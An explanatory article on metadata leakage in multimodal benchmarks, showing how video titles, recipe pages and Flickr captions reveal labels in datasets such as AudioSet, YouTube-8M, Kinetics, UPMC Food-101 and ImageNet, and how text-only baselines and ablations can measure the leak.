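# Metadata leakage in multimodal benchmarks: when titles and other web text give away the label, and how to test for it

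## What does it mean for a title to give away the label?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Many benchmarks for video, sound and images draw their items from the web, where videos have titles and photographs often have captions. Metadata leakage occurs when a model receives this text along with the item and the text gives away the answer, so the model can score well without using the video, sound or image itself.

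AudioSet, a benchmark for recognising sounds that Google released in 2017, shows how a title can give away the label. It holds over two million ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos, with labels from a list of 527 kinds of sound. Ellis (2017) explained in *Announcing AudioSet* that Google's team looked for excerpts in videos whose accompanying text suggested the right sound, such as one titled "Dogs Barking for 10 Hours". A person then went through the excerpt and answered a question such as "Do you hear a Bark?" A model that receives the title with the excerpt can get the label from the word "Barking", even without the soundtrack.

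An excerpt like this can reach a model through three modalities, or kinds of input: video frames, audio and text. The title is metadata, text that accompanies an item without being its content. Tags, descriptions and the surrounding web page are also metadata. "Bark" is a label, one of the correct classes for the item in the benchmark. The intended signal is the part of the input that the benchmark is meant to test. For AudioSet, that is the sound. In *Audio Set*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues set the goal of predicting the human labels "from audio alone".

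Gemmeke's team also used blind annotation, so the people who labelled the excerpts saw and heard them but had no access to the title or other metadata. Titles therefore could not influence their labels. A title can still match the label, though, because a video called "Dogs Barking for 10 Hours" very probably contains barking.

AudioSet's own test never included titles. They become an input only when a researcher adds them, as McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*. They studied missing-modality robustness, or how well a model performs when the modalities available at test time differ from those it trained on. For instance, a model might train on video and titles, then be tested on sound alone.

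### Naming, paraphrasing and hinting

McKinzie and colleagues wondered whether the titles "simply contain the label", in which case a model could solve the task from the text. To show what the titles look like, they printed ten random ones from AudioSet's evaluation set beside their labels. These examples show three quite different strengths of leak.

The strongest giveaway is a title that contains the label word. For example, the AudioSet clip titled "A Cappella Pitch Perfect Mashup" has the label "A capella". Literal overlap is the share of items whose text contains the words of their own label, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. A strict letter-by-letter search would miss this clip because the title spells "cappella" with two p's and the label has one. The clip also has four other labels (singing, music, choir and vocal music), so the rule must also specify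 whether one match out of five counts. A loose rule can produce false matches, as when a search for "Bang" counts a lecture on the Big Bang.

A title can also paraphrase or translate the label. One of the ten titles is Polish, "Klakson, który zwala z nóg", roughly "a car horn that knocks you off your feet", and the clip's labels include "Vehicle horn, car horn, honking". Another advertises a delay pedal for guitarists, a type of effects unit, and one of the clip's labels is "Effects unit". A search for the label words finds no match in either title, but a model that can translate the Polish or identify a delay pedal as an effects unit can get the label almost as surely as if the title contained it.

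A title gives away the label most weakly when the two are only correlated. "Tie Down Roping - 2013 NFR Round 8" is the title of a rodeo video, and the clip's only label is "Bang". Calf roping doesn't imply a bang, but if rodeo clips carry that label more often than other clips do, a model trained on pairs of titles and labels can learn to raise its confidence in "Bang" whenever a title looks like rodeo. A model could learn to make a similar guess from "COUPLES YOGA CHALLENGE", the title of a clip labeled "Breathing".

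A title carries information about a label whenever P(label | title), the chance of the label given the title, differs from P(label), the label's share among all clips. A title that names the sound moves the conditional probability towards 1. A rodeo title might raise the probability of "Bang" from, say, one in a thousand to one in fifty, which still leaves the label unlikely for any single clip but helps a model rank thousands of them. Some titles seem to give no information about the label. For example, another of the ten announces a season finale and Christmas special, and its clip has the labels "Brass instrument" and "Clarinet".

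### Scoring 46% without listening

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 clips split evenly among ten classes, with one label per clip. The title names the correct class for 400 clips and gives no hint for the other 600. A model that uses only the titles answers with the named class when there is one and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. It gets the 400 right, plus about 60 of the remaining 600, for an accuracy of about 46%, compared with 10% from guessing alone. In general, if a share *s* of the titles name the class and there are *k* equally common classes, the model's expected accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

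The 46% is a text-only baseline, the score of a model that receives only the text. Real models usually receive the sound as well, so their scores reflect both sources. Suppose a model is always right when the title gives away the label, and otherwise recognises the sound with accuracy *a*. Its score is 0.4 + 0.6*a*. If *a* is 50%, the model scores 70%, which overstates its accuracy at recognising sounds by 20 points. The score also understates improvement, since raising *a* from 50% to 60% lifts the score only from 70% to 76%.

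The leak can even reverse a ranking, so that a model that is worse at recognising sounds scores higher. Suppose one model ignores titles and recognises 60% of the sounds, so it scores 60%. Another recognises only 40% of the sounds but also reads the titles, and it scores 64%.

The title reader's accuracy can also be higher than the literal overlap. If the 600 titles that do not name the class still narrow it down to two candidates, the title reader guesses the class correctly for 300 of them and reaches 70% without any sound, while the literal overlap is still 40%.

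Two kinds of experiment can separate the title's contribution from the sound's. Modality ablation compares scores with a modality present, removed or replaced. In a shuffling test, each item keeps its label but gets another item's video, sound, image or text, and the experimenter checks whether the score falls. In the original toy case, shuffling the titles drops the title reader's score from 46% to about 10%, because another item's title names the right class only one time in ten. Shuffling the soundtracks leaves the score at 46%.

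### Scores for clips with several labels

Plain accuracy works when each clip has one label. AudioSet clips and the videos in YouTube-8M, a Google collection of about seven million videos, can have several. For such data, researchers use scores that measure how well a model ranks its predictions.

To calculate mean average precision (mAP), all the clips are first ranked for each class by the model's confidence that they belong to it. Precision at a given point in the ranking is the share of clips down to that point that do belong. *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) defines average precision for a class as the mean of the precision values at each clip that belongs to it. The mAP is the mean of these averages over classes.

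For example, a test set might have four clips, A to D, and two classes, "bark" and "siren". Clips A and C contain a bark, and clip D contains a siren. For "bark", the model ranks the clips A, B, C, D. The true barks are at positions 1 and 3, where precision is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. For "siren", it ranks them B, D, A, C. The only true siren is at position 2, where precision is 1/2, so the average precision is 0.50. The mAP is the mean of 0.83 and 0.50, about 0.67.

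Global average precision (GAP) throws the predictions for all classes into a single list. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *The YouTube-8M Kaggle Competition*, describe how it worked in a contest that they entered: each team submitted its 20 most confident labels per video, and the organisers sorted the predictions for all the videos together by confidence. To get the score, one adds up the precision at each correct prediction and divides by the total number of true labels. With the same four clips and some invented confidences, the top of the pooled list looks like this:

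| Position | Prediction | Confidence | Correct? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: bark | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | B: bark | 0.8 | no | |
| 3 | C: bark | 0.7 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | B: siren | 0.6 | no | |
| 5 | D: siren | 0.5 | yes | 3/5 |

The three precisions add up to 2.27, and dividing by the three true labels gives a GAP of 0.76. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. Papers often multiply them by 100.

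A leak affects mAP and GAP differently. mAP gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. In the baseline that Gemmeke's team published with AudioSet, "Music", which is present in over half the clips, and "Rattle" each counted for 1/485 of the result. Titles that give away a few rare sounds can therefore raise mAP noticeably. GAP counts each true label once, so common labels dominate. Neither score is the percentage of clips answered correctly. A random ranking gives a class an average precision roughly equal to its share of the clips, which is close to zero for a rare sound, so a text-only mAP that looks low can still be far above chance.

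### When a model may read the title

Using titles can be reasonable. A video platform that wants to find clips of dog fights has a title for every upload and little reason to hide the titles from its moderation system. A test with titles is right for that system, as long as uploaders keep writing titles in the same way. But the score from that test is misleading if someone reports it as a measure of how well the system recognizes sounds.

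Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a feature of how people interpret or use a score, an approach they take from educational and psychological testing. A measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with some further assumptions *A* (*M* ∧ *A* → *I*). In the toy case, *M* is the 46%. If *I* is "this model will label about 46% of new clips correctly, given titles like these", *A* consists of the usual statistical assumptions that the clips are fresh, representative and numerous enough. If *I* is "this model recognises 46% of the sounds", *A* must also include the assumption that the correct answers came from the sound, which is false. The same score can therefore support the first inference but not the second.

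The honest remedies, then, are to change the claim or to change the input. Benchmark designers also bear some responsibility, since a test that invites a false reading is a poor test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) places much of the responsibility on them. It uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question, and it advises designers to measure only that ability, if necessary by establishing baselines for the other skills a task draws on. A text-only baseline is one such check. Of the 445 papers presenting language-model benchmarks in its review, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so the figure describes practice in a neighbouring field.

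### Shortcuts and data leakage

A model that gets the label from a title is using a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark but does not use the intended signal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that such rules fail under harder or different conditions. Its standard example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. The paper also retells a story that is closer to the case of titles, because the animals in it passed a test of one sense by using another. Rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although their eyes are barely equipped for it. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s, so it serves only as an illustration.

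Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model learns. A title that leaks the label is such an opportunity, but a given model may ignore it or use it only when the sound is unclear. Inspecting the titles cannot show whether or when a model uses them. Testing on unseen clips cannot show this either if the clips come from the same source and their titles leak the label in the same way.

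Metadata leakage is a kind of data leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available". Many readers will know the term from a different problem, where test items appear in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list that as one type of leakage and the use of illegitimate features as another. Metadata leakage is of the second type, so it can affect a benchmark even when all its test items are new.

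The textbook cases of illegitimate features come from medicine. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, cites a sepsis prediction model from the US company Epic that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after they have diagnosed sepsis, so the input would not exist yet when the prediction was needed, and the model's score was misleading for any practical purpose. A video's title, by contrast, usually exists when the model has to answer. Whether it is legitimate depends on the purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly decline to subdivide this type of leakage, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular problem. They ask researchers to decide which inputs suit the task and to justify the choice.

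## How do labels and titles come to match?

Titles and labels match to some extent before anyone builds a dataset, because people who upload a video of a barking dog tend to mention the dog in the title. Dataset builders then strengthen the match, either by computing labels from the text or by using the text to choose which items to include. This section covers five datasets, ordered from the most direct link between text and label to the least direct. In the diagrams, an arrow means "influences".

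### Labels computed from text

The link between labels and titles is most direct in YouTube-8M. *YouTube-8M* (Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues, 2016) took its labels from an existing Google system that assigned topics to YouTube videos. The system's inputs include a video's metadata, its comments, the text of links to it and records of what people clicked on after a search. According to Google Research's *Announcing YouTube-8M*, the system also uses some analysis of the video's content.

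> title, description, comments, links, clicks → annotation system → label

People mainly influenced the list of topics. The team took about 50,000 entries from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of named things, choosing types that seemed visual, such as sports and tourist attractions. Three raters per topic then judged how hard it would be to identify in images or videos "without audio, titles, comments, etc", which left about 10,000 topics. The team sampled 10 million videos that the annotation system had matched to those topics, each with at least 1,000 views and lasting between two minutes and a little over eight. It kept all the topics that the system gave for each video. After dropping topics with fewer than 200 videos, the team had 8.26 million videos and 4,800 topics. A 2018 update reduced the dataset to 6.1 million videos and 3,862 topics. Analytics Vidhya's *Google has Released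 an Updated Version of its Open Source YouTube Dataset* (2018) reports that the new labels were still based on titles and descriptions as well as sound and images.

The raters had approved only the topic names and hadn't checked the labels of individual videos. To find out how good those labels were, the team had three people label each of about 8,000 test videos from scratch. These people agreed with 78.8% of the system's labels, but the system had found only 14.5% of the labels they thought applied.

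When many labels are missing, a model can also use the title to guess which labels the system assigned. Suppose a video called "Guitar lesson" shows a guitar and a piano, but the system labels it only "Guitar". A model that recognises both instruments loses points for predicting "Piano", unless it uses the title to guess which of the two the system labelled.

The minimum of 1,000 views probably makes labels match titles more closely. Gemmeke and colleagues used an internal Google system of the same kind for AudioSet and found it most reliable on popular videos, which have more metadata, links and comments. A popularity filter therefore favours videos with more text for the system to use.

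Abu-El-Haija and colleagues considered these labels "an excellent target" for models that work from content. That is reasonable for the data they released, which paired the labels with features computed from the video frames. But if a researcher adds the titles back, the model receives some of the text used to produce the labels.

### The search query as the label

UPMC Food-101 pairs photos of dishes with the web pages they came from. In *Recipe Recognition with Large Multimodal Food Dataset* (2015), Wang, Kumar and colleagues took 101 dish names from an existing dataset, ETHZ Food-101. For each, they searched Google Images for the name plus the word "recipes", collected the first 1,000 images and labeled them with the dish name. After removing very small images, they had 90,840, of which 86,574 came with text.

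> label ← dish name → search query → web page with photo and text

Here the label and the text both come from the dish name, so they match nearly as closely as they would if the label were taken from the text. Image search engines rely heavily on the words around a picture, so a page that ranks high for "hamburger recipes" very probably contains the word "hamburger".

Wang and colleagues added "recipes" to the query for two reasons. It steered the text towards how to make a dish, rather than where to eat it or whether it is junk food. It also kept out some irrelevant pictures, such as a "hamburger menu icon" or a "hamburger-like evening dress".

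Nobody checked the results by hand, and the team estimated that about 5% of the images in each category were irrelevant. The text for these images can fit the label better than the picture does. If the evening dress had slipped through, it would be labelled "hamburger" and its page would contain that word, but the photo would show a dress. A model that reads the page would get this item right, while a perfect recogniser of food would get it wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their text classifier's high score to "the bias introduced by our data crawling protocol".

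ETHZ Food-101 covers the same 101 dishes but does not have this problem. Its photos and labels came from people who uploaded their meals to a food website, and it includes no text.

### Title search followed by a human check

Kinetics, a DeepMind collection of clips of human actions, relied on people as well as text to assign labels. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, listed actions such as "playing violin" and "shaking hands" and looked for YouTube videos with matching titles. To find when the action happened in each video, they ran image classifiers over its frames. These classifiers had learned from Google Image Search, where users' responses to the results show which pictures fit a query like "climbing tree". The two highest-scoring moments in each video became candidate clips of about ten seconds.

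> title → candidate video → clip → workers' answers → label

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched the clips without sound and answered the question "Can you see a human performing the action class-name?", with the name of the action filled in. Up to five workers judged each clip, and it was included if at least three said yes. This left 306,245 clips in 400 classes, with each clip from a different video.

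The workers removed clips in which the action was missing, but every clip they accepted still came from a video with a matching title. The title can even give away the label when two labels would be right. Kay and colleagues mention clips of people brushing their teeth while dancing. Both are Kinetics actions, but such a clip will probably appear under only one of them, and the action mentioned in the title gives a model a good clue to which one.

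Later versions used more of the text. For Kinetics-700, Carreira, Noland and colleagues compared each query with a video's title, its metadata and the titles of related videos (*A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*, 2019). They also translated the queries from English into French, Portuguese and Spanish. They never ran out of candidates this way, but workers confirmed fewer of the weaker matches.

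Workers confirmed 92% of the candidates for "busking" but only 0.2% of those for "opening letter", and most of the actions with the lowest rates are not in the dataset. Carreira and colleagues give several reasons for the variation, including how long an action lasts and whether uploaders describe their videos in the query's words. The list of classes is therefore skewed towards actions that uploaders name in their titles.

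AudioSet used a similar procedure, with one additional way of using text to find clips. About half of its sound classes corresponded to topics that Google's internal annotation system already assigned to videos, so Gemmeke's team took clips from those videos. The team also searched titles and other metadata for the name of each sound. Matches to the names of broader categories counted too, but with less weight, and adding the word "sound" to the search made the results more precise. The team found some further candidates by looking for clips similar to ones that people had already verified.

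> title and other metadata → keyword search or annotation system → clip → raters' answers → label

The annotation system's inputs included metadata, such as the title. Three raters then judged each clip without seeing the title, and the majority vote decided the labels. If the first two raters agreed on every label, the team skipped the third. The raters were unanimous in 76.2% of votes.

They found the sound in 49% of the clips from the annotation system and 41% of those from metadata search. For classes that the annotation system did not cover, metadata search did worse, at 36%. So even when a title matched the label, the ten-second clip lacked the sound more often than not. Timing probably explains some of this, because the team usually started the clip 30 seconds into the video, whatever was happening then.

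Text also had a smaller influence on the choice of labels. The team compared the raters' answers with the words in each video's metadata to find labels that raters often misunderstood, and removed those labels. This was sensible quality control, but it probably favoured classes on which titles and raters agreed.

### Text recovered after the labelling

In ImageNet-Captions, the text was added years after the labels. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photos without captions, and its 1,000-class version was for years the standard test of image recognition. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original text for part of it. They started from 14.2 million web addresses that ImageNet's makers had published in 2011. Of these, 642,147 belonged to photos in those 1,000 classes on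 the sharing site Flickr. Removing photos that were not in the 2012 training set, and text with profanity, left 463,622 photos with titles, descriptions and tags.

Although this text was added late, it could have affected the labels, because much of it was already on Flickr when ImageNet's makers searched for photos. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how they queried several search engines, including Flickr's, with every synonym for a class. They sometimes added a broader term, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Italian. Flickr's search looks for the query in titles, descriptions and tags. Mechanical Turk workers then saw the candidate photos next to a definition of the class and picked the ones that contained an object of that class.

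> title, description, tags → search results for a class → candidate photo → workers' answers → label

Fang and colleagues counted how often the text contains the name of the photo's own class. The name appears in 51.6% of titles, 28.9% of descriptions and 73.8% of tag lists. For 93.8% of the photos, it appears in at least one of the three. They saw this as a good result because it means the captions are informative enough to train a model on. But if a test includes all three in the model's input, the text nearly always contains the answer. With titles alone, the input would contain the class name about half the time, and some of the other titles would still give hints. For example, a photo labeled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck".

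A second count by the same team gives a rough baseline for Flickr. Of 14.8 million photos with English titles or descriptions, only 11.4% had exactly one ImageNet class named in that text. The comparison exaggerates the effect of searching by text, because many of those photos show nothing on ImageNet's list, and the count ignored tags and left out photos whose text named several classes.

Text only partly determined which photos entered ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) measured how close in meaning each recovered caption was to its photo's class. Most were close, but for a minority, at least 5% of the other classes fitted the caption better on average. These photos were probably not selected for their text alone. Shirali and Hardt conclude that the images themselves strongly influenced selection, mainly through the workers who looked at them.

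Shirali and Hardt also built a dataset without that influence. From 400 million image-text pairs from the web, they selected images whose text contained an ImageNet class name or synonym and was close to the class's definition. In almost two-thirds of classes, these images were more varied than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on them. Shirali and Hardt therefore advise dataset builders who want variety to choose images by a short text. This makes sense if models will see only the images, but if they are also given the text, it is the worst case for leakage, because every item's text contains a name for its class.

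In ImageNet, the search query fixed a photo's label before any worker saw the photo, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) adds that workers could only accept or reject that label, not choose another.

Tsipras's team asked workers the same kind of question about 10,000 ImageNet photos, but offered several plausible labels for each photo, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the photos, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. This is compatible with the 99.7% precision that ImageNet's makers measured, because a photo can have more than one acceptable label. More than a fifth of the photos contained objects from several classes, and workers often could not tell similar classes apart. In such cases the search query, and so indirectly the text,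 determined which acceptable label became the official one.

### What blind annotation removes

An invented example shows why titles and labels still match after blind annotation. Suppose a platform has 100,000 clips, and 1,000 of them have "bark" in the title. A dog barks in 400 of those, or 40%, which is close to AudioSet's 41%. A dog also barks in 2% of the other 99,000 clips, or 1,980. In total, 2,380 clips contain a bark, and only 17% of them have the word in the title.

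Suppose a dataset builder searches clip titles for "bark" and sends the 1,000 results to raters who cannot see the titles and never make a mistake. The raters confirm 400 clips, and the builder discards the rest. The builder then does the same for "siren", with the same numbers, and no title contains both words. In the finished dataset of 800 clips, all 400 labeled "Bark" have "bark" in the title, and none of the 400 labeled "Siren" do. A model can therefore get every label right from the titles alone, even though the raters never saw them.

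Searching by title raised the share of "Bark" clips with the word in the title from 17% to 100%. Among clips with "bark" in the title, discarding those that raters rejected raised the share that contain a bark from 40% to 100%. Careful raters make the titles more reliable because they reject the clips whose titles would have misled a model.

The effect in AudioSet is milder. The dataset includes only "present" ratings, but a clip without a bark could still be included if raters heard something else in it, such as speech. If 300 of the 600 rejected clips had stayed in the dataset for that reason, 57% of the "bark" titles (400 of 700) would have a "Bark" label, still more than the 40% on the platform.

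Blind annotation does prevent a different problem, which is titles influencing the raters. Suppose the raters could see the titles, and this led them to report a bark in 100 of the 600 clips that had none. A fifth of the "Bark" labels would be wrong, and a model that reads titles would be marked correct for repeating the error. With blind raters, P(yes | clip, title) = P(yes | clip), so the title doesn't affect the answer for a given clip. But leakage depends on P(label | title). In the toy dataset, 100% of clips with a "bark" title are labeled "Bark", compared with 50% of all clips.

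The title also affects which labels raters are asked about. If dogs bark in 2% of the siren clips too, 8 of the 400 contain a bark but lack the label "Bark" because nobody asked about it. Two clips with the same mixture of siren and barking can get different labels because their titles differ, even though every answer was blind and correct. AudioSet's makers reduced this problem by asking about every label that any of their methods had suggested for a clip. They also asked about "Speech" and "Music" for almost every clip, whatever its title, although the title had often influenced which clips were selected in the first place.

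## How much of a score can web text supply by itself?

The way a dataset was built shows how its text might give away the labels, but measuring the leak requires training a model on the text alone. The 2015 paper that introduced UPMC Food-101 did this, and its text-only model named the right dish for 82% of the recipe pages. The best image features it tested reached 40%.

### Recognising a dish from its recipe page

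Wang and colleagues tested every method the same way. From the items with both a photo and text, they randomly drew 600 per dish for training and tested on the rest. They did this ten times and averaged the accuracy. Guessing among 101 dishes would score about 1%. The classifier was always a linear support vector machine, a simple method that learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weighted features, so the differences between scores come mostly from the features.

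For the text, the features were weighted word counts. The team stripped the code from each page, reduced words to their stems, and dropped very common words as well as words found on fewer than 11 pages. Each remaining word *w* on a page *D* got a weight called TF-IDF:

> weight(*w*, *D*) = (count of *w* on *D* / count of all words on *D*) × log(number of pages / number of pages containing *w*)

TF-IDF gives zero weight to a word that occurs on every page, because log 1 = 0. It multiplies the frequency of a word that occurs on one page in a hundred by log 100, or about 4.6. Roughly one page in a hundred came from the search for "hamburger recipes", and most of those pages presumably contain "hamburger". TF-IDF therefore gives the dish name a large weight on the pages where it is the right answer, so it is very good for recovering a search query.

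A second text method scored 67.21%, against 82.06% for TF-IDF. The team used word2vec, which represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for all the words on a page. Averaging obscures individual words, so a page about ravioli looks much like a page about gnocchi. Wang and colleagues suggested that collecting the pages by dish name gave TF-IDF a further advantage.

Dish names can't explain the whole 82%, though. The team kept only stems of 6 to 18 letters, a rule that, taken literally, removes the dish name "pizza". The classifier would have had to recognise pizza pages from words like "mozzarella", or from run-together strings of the kind found in the team's vocabulary, such as "beefnoodl". Nobody measured how the score divides between dish names and ingredients.

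The image features were weak by later standards. Two hand-designed methods scored 23.96% and 28.59%, and two neural networks trained on ImageNet scored 33.91% and 40.21%. ImageNet has few food classes, and the team did not retrain the networks on food. The irrelevant photos in UPMC Food-101 seem to have mattered little. Using the better network and 600 training photos per dish, the team got 40.56% on UPMC and 42.54% on ETHZ Food-101, the cleaner dataset with the same dishes.

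Finally, the team combined the two classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores for each dish. Accuracy rose to 85.10%, which is 3 points higher than the text classifier alone and 45 points higher than the photo classifier alone. A reader who saw only the combined score could easily mistake it for a good result in food recognition.

### A smaller gap ten years later

Image models have closed most of the gap since then. Kabir, Mondal and Moni (2025), in *Batch Augmentation with Unimodal Fine-tuning for Multimodal Learning*, tested two newer image networks on the same dataset. Their text model was small, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and used only the page titles as input. One title, "Mom's Maple-Apple Pie Recipe | Taste of Home", has the label "apple_pie".

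| Year | Image model | Image alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ImageNet network, not retrained | 40.21% | 82.06% (whole page) | 85.10% |
| 2025 | ResNet-50 | 59.03% | 83.43% (title) | 89.72% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/16 | 76.05% | 83.43% (title) | 92.63% |

The text's lead over the best image model fell from 42 points to 7. The two studies split the data differently, so small differences between the rows mean little, but this drop is large. The photo also contributes more than before, adding 9 points to the title's score with ViT-L/16.

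The image-only figures may understate what these networks can do. When Kabir and colleagues changed how they trained the image part, ResNet-50's combined score rose from 85.60% to 89.72% with the same titles. *Multimodal Negative Learning*, also from 2025, lists a better text model at 86.46% on text alone, and QMF, a method of combining text and images, at 92.90%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the photos rather than the image models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that an item labelled "hamburger" may show raw patties or a stew. If the makers' estimate of 5% irrelevant photos is right, even a perfect food recogniser would score only around 95%.

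Researchers still use the dataset despite this. *MoRA* (2025), which proposes a method for handling missing modalities, treats it as one of three standard benchmarks. Missing-modality results on this dataset need careful reading, because losing the photo and losing the text affect performance very differently.

Medical images, like food photos, can do worse than the text that accompanies them. *UniMod* (2026) compares the two on two datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Text alone beat images alone on both, by 0.814 to 0.734 and by 0.961 to 0.909. The paper warns that the clinical text may contain explicit diagnostic cues. This text did not come from the web, but its scores raise the same problem of interpretation.

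### Putting the titles back into YouTube-8M

Abu-El-Haija and colleagues defined the YouTube-8M task as producing labels for a video "given its frames". In *Truly Multi-modal YouTube-8M Video Classification with Video, Audio, and Text*, Wang, Manek and colleagues (2017) added the titles back, along with the uploaders' keywords.

The team had placed 22nd of 650 in the YouTube-8M contest with a system that used only frames and sound. Afterwards they downloaded the videos' text, using the identifiers that the organisers had published for the training and validation sets. They got usable text for only about two-thirds of the dataset, because some videos had disappeared, others did not allow embedding, and many had text in other languages. The test set's identifiers were secret, so the results with text come from the validation set, where about 884,000 videos had both a usable title and usable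 keywords.

A neural network processed each title in runs of one to eight words to capture word order. Keyword order should not matter, so the team sorted words into 1,024 clusters of similar meaning and counted how many keywords fell into each. A final classifier combined these text features with the frame and sound features.

| Input | GAP | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 77.6 | 31.9 |
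| Titles and keywords | 65.4 | 50.0 |
| All of these | 86.7 | 62.8 |

Adding text raised GAP by 9.1 points, from 77.6 to 86.7. However, the 77.6 comes from a single model. The team's contest entry, which averaged several models, scored 81.1 on the same validation set without text, 5.6 points below the score with text. Averaging several models that use text might have raised the 86.7 as well.

On mAP, text alone beats frames and sound by 18 points. Rare labels count for more in mAP than in GAP, and most of the 4,716 labels are rare (ten labels account for just over half of all label appearances). When the team plotted scores by how common each label was, frames and sound did better on the most common labels, while text did better on the many rare ones.

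The plot fits two explanations equally well. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that text expresses high-level meaning directly, so a model needs fewer examples to learn from it. The other is that a rare label is often the name of something specific, such as a video game, and people who upload footage of a game tend to put its name in the title. Google's annotation system could read that title too when it assigned the label.

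### Deleting the label words

The team recognized that titles and keywords "may directly contain the class labels", which would let a model do well without good video and audio features. They gave three reasons for thinking this was not a serious problem.

First, they report an overlap of only about 10% between the text and the labels. They call this the share of examples in which a label appears in the text, but the calculation they describe is different. For each video, they took the proportion of title or keyword words that were among its labels, then averaged over videos. By that rule, a ten-word title containing "guitar" counts as 10% even though it names the label "Guitar". The figure could therefore be about 10% even if most titles name a label.

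The second reason was that a simple word-based model did badly. This model estimated the probability of a label *l* from the words *k*₁, …, *k*ₘ by treating the words as independent:

> P(*l* | *k*₁, …, *k*ₘ) ∝ P(*l*) × P(*k*₁ | *l*) × … × P(*k*ₘ | *l*)

The simple model reached a GAP of 19.2 with titles and 22.6 with keywords, while the neural networks reached 53.5 and 46.2. The team inferred that the networks had found a deeper relationship between text and labels. But some of the difference probably comes from how the simple model calculates confidence. Its formula treats labels as alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1, so a video with three correct labels cannot get high confidence for all of them. Multiplying many word probabilities also tends to produce confidences that are far too extreme. Both faults lower GAP, because it compares confidences across videos. The simple model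 could therefore have scored poorly even if it was good at spotting label words.

The third reason was an experiment, and it is the most informative of the three. It went roughly as follows, with an invented title as the example:

1. Take a video labelled "Guitar" with the title "Easy guitar lesson for beginners".
2. Delete every word that matches one of that video's own labels. The title becomes "Easy lesson for beginners".
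3. Do this for the other videos, each time using the video's own labels. A video called "Guitar Hero gameplay" that lacks the label "Guitar" keeps the word.
4. Train the title network again on the edited titles, and the keyword network on the edited keywords.
5. Compare the new scores with the old ones.

| Text | GAP with all words | GAP without label words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 53.5 | 41.0 | 12.5 |
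| Keywords | 46.2 | 38.9 | 7.3 |

After the team deleted words, the networks kept 77% of their score for titles and 84% for keywords. The team thought the score fell more for titles because deleting words breaks up sentences. They concluded that their system "is not reliant on trivial matching" and had learned good features from the video, audio and title text.

The conclusion about video and audio does not follow, because the networks in this experiment received only text. Their scores cannot show whether the full model makes good use of frames and sound when it also receives a title.

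The part about matching is right in a narrow sense, because a network that scores 41.0 without the label words must be using other words. But those words can also give away the label. For example, deleting "guitar" from "Fender Stratocaster guitar review" leaves the name of a famous guitar. Synonyms and topic words such as "chords" or "fretboard" can reveal the label too.

This problem is worse because Google's annotation system used titles and other metadata to produce the labels, so a text model can score well by imitating how that system read the text. If the system had learned to assign "Guitar" to videos with "Stratocaster" in the title, a second model could learn the same rule from the labels, and deleting the word "guitar" from the text would not stop it. Wang, Manek and colleagues wrote that if the system's signals depended directly on video or audio, contestants would just be learning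 to copy another machine-learning model. They did not apply this argument to text, where it is at least as strong.

The deletion is also flawed. The team used the labels to decide which words to remove, so the edited text still contains some information about the labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos have the label "Guitar", and the word "guitar" is in the titles of 80 of those videos and 20 of the other 900.

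| | Share labelled "Guitar", before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Titles with "guitar" | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Titles without "guitar" | 20 of 900 (2%) | 100 of 980 (10%) |

The deletion turns the word from a strong sign that the label applies into a perfect sign that it does not. A network that uses word order may also detect gaps, as in "How to play in ten minutes", which is evidently missing the name of an instrument or game.

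The effect on the result depends on whether the team also edited the validation text, which they did not report. If they did, the network could use these traces during the test, and 41.0 overstates what the remaining words give away. If they left the validation titles intact, the network had learned that the word "guitar" rules out the label "Guitar" and was then tested on real guitar videos with that word in the title, so 41.0 is too low.

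A cleaner experiment would delete the names of all 4,716 classes from every title, regardless of the video's labels, in both training and validation. "Guitar Hero gameplay" would then lose the word "Guitar" too. A control run that deleted the same number of random words would show how much of the drop in score comes from disrupting the wording of the titles.

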